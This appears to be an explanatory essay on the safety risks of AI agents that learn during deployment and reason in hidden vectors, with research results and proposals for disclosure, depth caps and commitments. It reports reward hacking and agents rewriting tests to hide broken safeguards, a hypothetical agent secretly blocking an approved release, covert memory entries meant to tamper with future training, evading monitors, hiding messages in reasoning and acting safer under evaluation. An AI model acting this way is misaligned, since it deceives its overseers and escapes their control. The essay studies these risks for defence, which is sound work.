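*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which learning on the job could change a model's goals: poorly chosen incentives, reflection on its own values, and spread between instances. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that encourage cheating, but they lose control of the incentives once the model is learning from customers' work. The essay compares the effect of bad incentives to the way people who bill by the hour gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

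Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing software and gets credit for every ticket it closes. In its first week, it correctly updates some outdated tests. It then starts updating every test that fails, and in week six it changes a correct test that was failing because the software charged customers twice.

| | Text notes | Latent memory | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | A note about one outdated test | Some new vectors | Small changes to many weights |
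| Week 3 | A general rule to update failing tests | More vectors, which a tool might link to testing | Further changes, with no separate entry for the rule |
| Week 6 | The rule and the altered test | The altered test, with a cause that is hard to find | The altered test, with a cause spread across the network |

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this with text notes in *The Memory Trap*. Agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated tests for code they were not allowed to edit, so changing the test was the right fix. They then received cases in which the test was correct and the code had a broken safeguard. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. In 33 of 60 attempts at this case across five Claude models, agents with notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with none of 15 attempts without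 memory.

The same kind of notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without notes and 74% with them. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, rose only from 18% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues separate two sources of error. Let H be the situations in which a lesson really applies, N the situations that the note covers, and A the situations in which the agent acts on it. The agent goes wrong in situation x if

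x ∈ A and x ∉ H.

If x is in N, the note was too broad. Otherwise, the note had sensible limits and the agent applied it outside them.

Both errors occurred when users asked agents to stop requesting confirmation during minor clean-up work. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. In simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, these notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81%. But a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm it would do, so an overseer could read every note and still misjudge the risk.

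Giving agents the raw transcript of the earlier sessions usually did less damage than giving them their own notes. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the broken safeguards in 82.3% of attempts with notes, 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory. Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with latent memory. It might act more like a transcript if it preserved the original circumstances, and more like a note if it kept only the general lesson.

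Stored preferences can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models text memories about traits such as impatience or attention to cost. In contexts where the preference didn't apply, these memories led the models to choose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 38% to 83%, depending on the model. With neutral memories, the rates were 5% to 12%.

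*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested both notes and weight changes. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary coding work. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. In a separate experiment, two small models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had invented, and their safety scores gradually declined.

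These results are good evidence that agents learn bad habits from harmless work. But these habits are lessons applied too widely, and it is still conjecture that they would develop into a goal the agent pursued across many kinds of task.

### Reflection that reorganises values

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian may decide that the intuitions mattered only because they promoted welfare.

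*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could trigger this. An agent's goals may conflict, or it may face a situation where nobody has defined what people want. Developers may encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. A change in how the agent understands the world could also trigger it. For example, an agent that valued conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, then value something else or nothing.

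Suppose the billing agent has instructions to work quickly, protect customers and obey its manager. In week two, the manager wants to release an update that will overcharge a few people. The agent decides that protecting customers is the purpose behind all its other instructions. In week four, it uses this principle to settle a case nobody anticipated. In week six, it secretly holds back a release its manager approved.

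If the agent keeps text notes, an overseer could find the new principle in week two and object before it affects anything else. With latent memory, what the overseer can see depends on how the agent reasons. An agent that reasons in words would leave its argument in the week-two transcript, but no readable record would connect that argument to the decision in week six. If the agent also reasons in vectors, the overseer might see only the delayed release. If the agent learns through changes to its weights, an overseer could give it the same dilemma every week and notice when its answer shifts, but this works only for dilemmas that someone has thought to test.

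The new principle isn't obviously bad, and according to the essay, some reorganisation of values will probably be desirable. But the essay warns that the outcome is unpredictable and that memory makes it last. Until recently, whatever a model concluded about its values disappeared when the chat ended.

The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals. An agent can ask how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay argues that planning already involves questioning subgoals, so even an agent built only to be capable would learn to question goals in general. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent would question its main goals.

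This route is still mostly conjecture because direct evidence is scarce. *MicroVerse* (2026) introduces a simulation for measuring how agents edit a profile of their own identity. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions and found that even frontier models can drift from their usual manner as assistants. In a simulated trading job, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, though many could still drift when earlier context primed them to. Drifting in manner, or away from an assigned goal, is different from reasoning towards a new value.

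### Spread through shared memory

If 50 copies of the billing agent share one memory, a lesson that one copy learns can reach all of them. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values are especially likely to spread this way. An instance whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share its goals, unlike one whose only goal is to finish its task. Many of the values that give an instance a reason to spread them are also dangerous.

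Mallen gave the example of an AI that objects to how its company treats AI systems. It occasionally adds an entry to a memory that people can't read, so that later instances will care more about the issue. Over time, the concern might grow strong enough for the AI to secretly tamper with future models' training data. Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear real example.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that part of this process can happen in text. A prompt gave one agent a harmful or unwanted aim that it had no means to carry out, and an ordinary agent with an unrelated task then read the first agent's memory. The second agent carried out the aim in 58% of runs when the prompt had stated it outright, in 18% when the prompt had described only the first agent's values, and in none when the first agent's prompt was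 neutral.

In five of the eight tests in which the memory kept growing, the effect showed almost no decline after 100 unrelated sessions. In one of the other three, the model identified the entry as malicious in a later session and added a warning. The researchers searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour, so the percentages show what is possible and don't estimate how often it would happen in normal use.

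Bad habits can spread more easily than planted aims. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a shared record of their teammates' work and a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

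Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem. The table gives the share of agents that cheated on it, which is the most useful result for comparing kinds of memory.

| What carried over | After an accepted cheat | After an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Only the first agent's written notes | 39% | 32% |

The written notes left out most of the habit. A new agent that loaded the complete cache would be in the same position as one that continued the conversation, so it would probably inherit the full effect. A compressed latent memory might carry part of it. Both predictions are inferences, since Vaid didn't test saved vectors. Supporters say the main advantage of latent memory is that it keeps details a written summary loses, but those details can include bad habits as well as useful knowledge.

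In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, however, notes usually made behaviour worse than transcripts did. An agent that keeps its memory as text may leave out a bad lesson because it doesn't think it worth recording, but writing the lesson down as a rule may strengthen it.

An overseer of the 50 billing agents could search a shared text file for a suspicious rule, find out which copy wrote it and delete it. With latent memory, the software could still record which copy stored a vector and how often the others retrieved it, but the overseer would need other tools to learn what the vector meant. If the company combined everything the copies learned into one set of weights, all 50 would change together, and it could be impossible to tell which copy's experience had caused a given change.

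### Why tests before release say less

When developers test a model with fixed weights and no memory, they test what people will use. If W₀ and M₀ are the weights and memory at release, the tests sample from

P(answer given question, W₀, M₀).

After t sessions, an agent that keeps learning gives its users answers from

P(answer given question, Wₜ, Mₜ).

The more the weights or memory change, the less the original results apply to the agent in use. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many methods of training a model to behave well assume a single base model that doesn't change.

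The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that updates its weights during use. The assistant first passes a test showing that it refuses to write malicious software. Over the next six months, some users complain about refusals, and most of them have legitimate reasons for their requests, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that complying usually satisfies users, so it refuses less often. The test result no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it.

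Repeating the tests helps, but the Oxford article warns that a model might learn from the tests. It could become more cautious whenever a conversation resembled an evaluation, so its test results would look better than its ordinary behaviour.

Latent memory creates a similar problem even if the weights never change. Testers could fill a memory bank with as many artificial entries as an agent would collect in six months. But Redwood Research points out that they could not easily reproduce the bank's history, because each entry depends on which earlier entries survived and how they affected the agent's actions.

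Lasting memory also makes rare events more important. Suppose one session in 1,000 produces a harmful lesson that stays in memory. A test of 500 separate sessions would miss this completely with a probability of

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If the 50 billing agents each complete 40 sessions, the chance that at least one of them stores such a lesson is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The numbers are illustrative, calculated as if sessions were independent. If copies of the model share a memory, one bad session could affect all of them until someone removes the lesson, whereas without memory its effects would end with the session.

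Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data would also offer less protection, because an agent could learn that material later. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that look harmless individually. If the agent stores what it learns as text, developers can at least run a filter over that text.

### Copyable files and reversible updates

Text memory has its own risks. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can copy them and start another agent with the same personality and aims, without stealing the model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that text is more dangerous in this respect, but treats shared memories that people can't read as the greater concern overall. Taking away an agent's memory tool doesn't fully prevent it from passing on its aims. When Das and colleagues did so, agents left their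 aims in ordinary files, and later agents still carried them out in 11% of runs.

A reply to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that harmful aims are unlikely to appear for the first time during use. Choosing which text memories to keep puts much weaker and more benign pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, so ordinary use probably won't make a model seek power if training hasn't. According to the reply, this argument is weaker when a developer has worked hard to prevent scheming in training but done nothing about it afterwards. The argument also applies less well to a latent memory trained end to end, which could shape the stored vectors much more strongly.

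Developers can limit how far an agent drifts. Mallen notes that a company can almost always reset an agent to its original state, which was not badly misaligned. The company can also restrict what an update may change. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a 48-layer model seven tasks in sequence and measured how much its internal vectors changed on general mathematics and code.

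| What the updates changed | Change on mathematics | Change on code |
|---|---|---|
| A separate memory table | 26% | 15% |
| A new LoRA adapter for each task, merged into the model | 64% | 35% |
| One shared LoRA adapter | 97% | 39% |

With the memory table, almost all the change came with the first task, while both LoRA versions kept drifting. Developers can also inspect and reverse changes to individual rows of the table. The experiment measured vectors, not goals, and a small change in the wrong place could still matter. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can learn without gradually altering its whole network.

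Strict limits might prevent the most ambitious kinds of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most jobs, while problems such as cancer research might need updates without a fixed limit. It also suggests that companies could plausibly keep agents with such updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots to everyone else.

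Learning after release could also improve a model's alignment. Laws, social norms and users' wishes change, and a model trained once can't keep up with them. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that follows current preferences without abandoning older safeguards. In simplified notation, it minimises

L = L_current + λR − γM.

L_current measures how badly the model meets people's present preferences, R measures how far it has moved from behaviour that developers approved earlier, and M stands for an optional memory of past preferences. The weights λ and γ determine how much R and M count. A high λ protects old safeguards but makes old mistakes harder to correct.

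If the billing agent altered a correct test, for example, its developer could teach it the difference that day instead of waiting for the next model. An agent that remembered its earlier work could also explain its actions better, provided it was honest. But it is unclear whether methods that teach skills well would teach values equally well. If the correction were stored in text notes, the developer could check a month later that it was still there. With latent memory or changed weights, the developer would have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether later experience had weakened the correction.

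## What developers could measure, disclose and avoid

Companies decide how much latent reasoning their models can do, and outsiders usually learn little about those decisions. The public heard about Astra's loops only through a leak. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the leak, would make it routine for companies to disclose such decisions, without requiring them to give up any design.

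### Reports on unreleased models

Redwood wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Without these reports, public research on monitorability could fall behind. Reporting on prototypes could also expose a problematic design early, when it is easier to abandon than after years of investment.

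Each report would give the greatest depth among models in regular use and the depth of those most widely used inside the company. To protect trade secrets, a company could give its figures as multiples of an open model's depth, calculated by the same published method. This would also make the figures easier to compare, since Redwood and Google DeepMind count depth differently. An outside evaluator could check the figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false figures.

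Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports checking internal models but calls for much more access. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, so evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards becoming such an evaluator. Interviews may be enough to verify a depth figure, which depends on a few facts about the design, but they reveal much less about how a model behaves.

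Redwood wants companies to publish evidence about monitorability every six months or so, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one suggested test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor reads its reasoning. They first tell the model to avoid detection, then search for a better prompt, and finally train it to evade the monitor. Some training may be necessary because a model that is only asked to evade the monitor could deliberately do it badly.

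Companies could also check whether a new design improves hidden reasoning more than it improves general ability. Redwood suggests using ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. A simple version of the comparison is

excess = N − r × G,

where G is the rise in the overall index, N is the rise when the model writes no reasoning, and r is how much N has usually risen for each point of G. If r were 0.8, and a design raised the overall index by 5 points and the no-CoT index by 10, the excess would be 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. These numbers are illustrative.

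Depth reports would not show gains in hidden reasoning that come from better pretraining. draganover therefore wants every frontier laboratory to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without chain-of-thought reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders can already run some of the other tests because OpenAI released most of the datasets in its monitorability suite in April, along with code for calculating the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

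Finally, Redwood wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that one is safe to monitor, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how many researchers and how much computing power it devotes to them, so outsiders would have some warning before such a model exists.

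### Memories and messages between agents

Agents can share a lot of hidden information without adding much depth. For example, one agent might read a company's files and pass part of its key-value cache to another. If the second agent loads the cached vectors into the same layers that produced them, the longest chain of computation hardly grows. But the second agent now has information that someone reading their messages would not see.

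For this reason, Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, share memories stored as vectors, or receive parts of one another's caches.

A company might also train a model that reasons at length in vectors, then train an ordinary text model on the first model's written output. The second model would have a low depth, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that it could inherit abilities it would not have learned while people monitored its reasoning, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They recommend that companies disclose when they train models this way.

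### A ban, a cap or a test

In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) treated OpenAI's reported technique as crossing a safety red line. A ban on any added recurrence is simple and leaves no loop count for a company to increase later. But it would also cover designs that add little hidden depth. Mamba, for example, carries a latent state from token to token, but the same result can be computed largely in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues count only a moderate increase in depth.

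The table compares three options: banning recurrence, allowing some under a cap (hypothetically, twice the depth of a comparable ordinary model), and testing each design.

| Design | Ban | Cap at twice ordinary depth | Evidence from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Barred | Probably allowed | Would need its own tests |
| Ordinary model looped twice | Barred | Allowed | Would need its own tests |
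| DiffusionGemma | Barred | Barred, at 28.6 times | About as monitorable as ordinary Gemma |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | Barred | Barred, at 1,000 times | None at frontier scale |

DiffusionGemma is the best argument for testing each design. A cap would rule it out unless the vectors it carries between rounds counted as readable, and Engels and colleagues had to study the trained model to show that they were readable. A good result for one model shouldn't exempt later ones, because their training may differ.

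Test results come late, when a company has already paid to train a frontier model and has a strong incentive to decide that the model passed. Depth can be calculated before training starts, when changing the design is still cheap.

Companies could also try to get around a cap. Sheffield and colleagues describe a system that turns its final vectors into long blocks of text and back into vectors for the next pass. If the text is detailed enough to rebuild the vectors almost perfectly, the system has full latent recurrence, even though all its reasoning passes through words. Their definition counts that text as unreadable, but to apply it, an auditor would need to know how the company trained the system.

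The most practical option is probably to use depth to decide which designs need testing, and to set the pass mark in advance. Ordinary models could then go ahead without testing, while a company that wanted its model to use 1,000 continuous thoughts would have to show that overseers could still detect misconduct. Each new model's depth should be compared with that of a fixed older model. If each model only had to stay within twice the depth of the last, depth could increase eightfold in three generations without triggering a test.

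### Restraint under competition

A company that avoids latent reasoning may lose customers to one that doesn't. Let b be the company's benefit from adopting it, c the cost of weaker monitoring to the company, and e the cost to everyone else. The company gains if

b > c,

but adoption is worthwhile overall only if b > c + e. With b = 10, c = 4 and e = 20, the company gains 6 while the overall loss is 14. Once several rivals have adopted the technique, one company's restraint also does less to protect the public. This is the logic behind Pachocki's warning, reported by Constantin, about a race into unmonitorability.

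The pressure is weaker today than this argument suggests. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a larger ordinary model did slightly better than a model with latent feedback for the same training compute. Readable reasoning is also commercially useful because engineers can use it to find faults. Companies would therefore give up little by making an agreement now, but one would become harder to reach if latent reasoning began to offer a large advantage.

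*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates brokers in the United States. Such a body could hold every member to the same monitorability tests, but it would miss internal prototypes if it tested only models about to be deployed. An agreement among these three companies also wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

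Developers might reduce the temptation to use neuralese by improving text reasoning. One proposal would let a model write several tokens in each pass while it reasons, then return to one at a time for its final answer. But even ten tokens per pass would carry only a tiny fraction of the information a vector can hold. The proposal also leaves out how a model could choose many good tokens at once.

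Writing more text per pass could also make the reasoning harder to follow. Sheffield and colleagues think a sentence at a time would be fine but 10,000 tokens at once would be concerning. They also mention the opposite worry, that a very narrow channel might encourage a model to pack coded information into its words.

Another option is to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a reward based on how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. Developers would still need to test it on models with latent recurrence.

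The main objection to limiting latent reasoning is that developers could miss out on useful abilities. If latent reasoning made an AI much better at medical research, for example, a permanent ban could lead to avoidable deaths. The Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need written reasoning only "all else equal", and only until interpretability offers similar insight. Its example of a worthwhile sacrifice is giving up a slight improvement in capability to avoid a large loss of legibility, which doesn't settle what to do about a large improvement. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) is stricter, arguing that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutiny. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a large advantage for latent reasoning, so the objection is a better reason to review limits regularly than to reject them now.

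### Readable memory and reversible updates

For continual learning, developers could similarly prefer text memory wherever it works nearly as well as the alternatives. An agent would save each memory with a visible command and reason in words when using it, and people could edit or delete it. Storing memories as text isn't enough for oversight, because if software selects them by comparing vectors, an overseer may not know why a memory came up, and the agent may act on it without mentioning it.

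Text memory could keep an early lead because developers would build tools that rely on readable files and use those files to diagnose faults. A latent memory would then have to be substantially better to justify replacing text. But Liang and colleagues found that agents can still pick up bad habits from readable notes, and that the original transcripts often did less harm. A company that prefers text should therefore keep the transcripts as well as the agent's summaries of them.

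Some jobs may need changes to a model's weights. One untested idea is to keep the original model as a reference and limit how far the updated model can depart from it during a task. After each token, the software would add the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities to a running total. The original model would take over once

Σ KL(P_updated ‖ P_original) > B,

where B is the allowance for the task. If the updated model departed by an average of 0.01 bits per token, an allowance of 20 bits would last for 2,000 tokens. The hope is that the updated model would learn to save its departures for moments when its new knowledge mattered most.

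A small allowance could still permit serious harm. Suppose the original model had a 1% chance of approving a suspicious payment, and the updated model had a 99% chance. That change uses about 6.5 bits, so an allowance of 20 bits would cover three such decisions. A company would also need to limit what the agent could do, and save a copy of the model before each update in case it had to be restored. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't recover the money, and would remove useful lessons the agent had learned since then.

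A cap based only on depth could make this problem worse, because the measure by Sheffield and colleagues leaves out training between sessions. To stay below the cap, a company might replace a deletable file of vectors with nightly weight updates that are just as hard to read and harder to undo. Companies should separately report what their agents can change as they learn, how often they change it, and whether people can reverse it.

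### Commitments by the end of 2026

Governments have mostly focused on reporting and voluntary standards. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 request that developers evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

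| Organisation | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will report monitorability results with new models | Voluntary commitment |
| OpenAI | Wants to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models | Statement of intent |
| Google DeepMind | Published a depth measure and applied it to DiffusionGemma | Research |
| Anthropic | Published its base models' perplexity and is investing in monitors that read vectors | Current practice |
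| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Discussed a shared testing body | Talks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Prefers architectures that need written reasoning | Non-binding recommendation |
| EU AI Office | Receives filings that cover monitorability | Required under the code |
| UK AISI | Is developing best practice | Voluntary |

OpenAI has acted on its commitment to report declines in monitorability, since the Astra system card included results that reflected badly on the model. But the commitment does not require OpenAI to prevent such declines. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth described existing models and set no limit for later ones. His call in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and international coordination is also a statement of intent.

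OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, even though it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, although the company is investing more in other methods. OpenAI could make a stronger commitment by specifying what it would do if monitorability fell below a certain level, such as restricting a model's access to sensitive systems or delaying its release.

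The EU filing gives a regulator information that a company might otherwise keep private, but the reporting duty does not ban any architecture. The filing goes to the AI Office and may not give independent researchers the evidence they need to check the company's claims, which is why Redwood wants the main findings made public.
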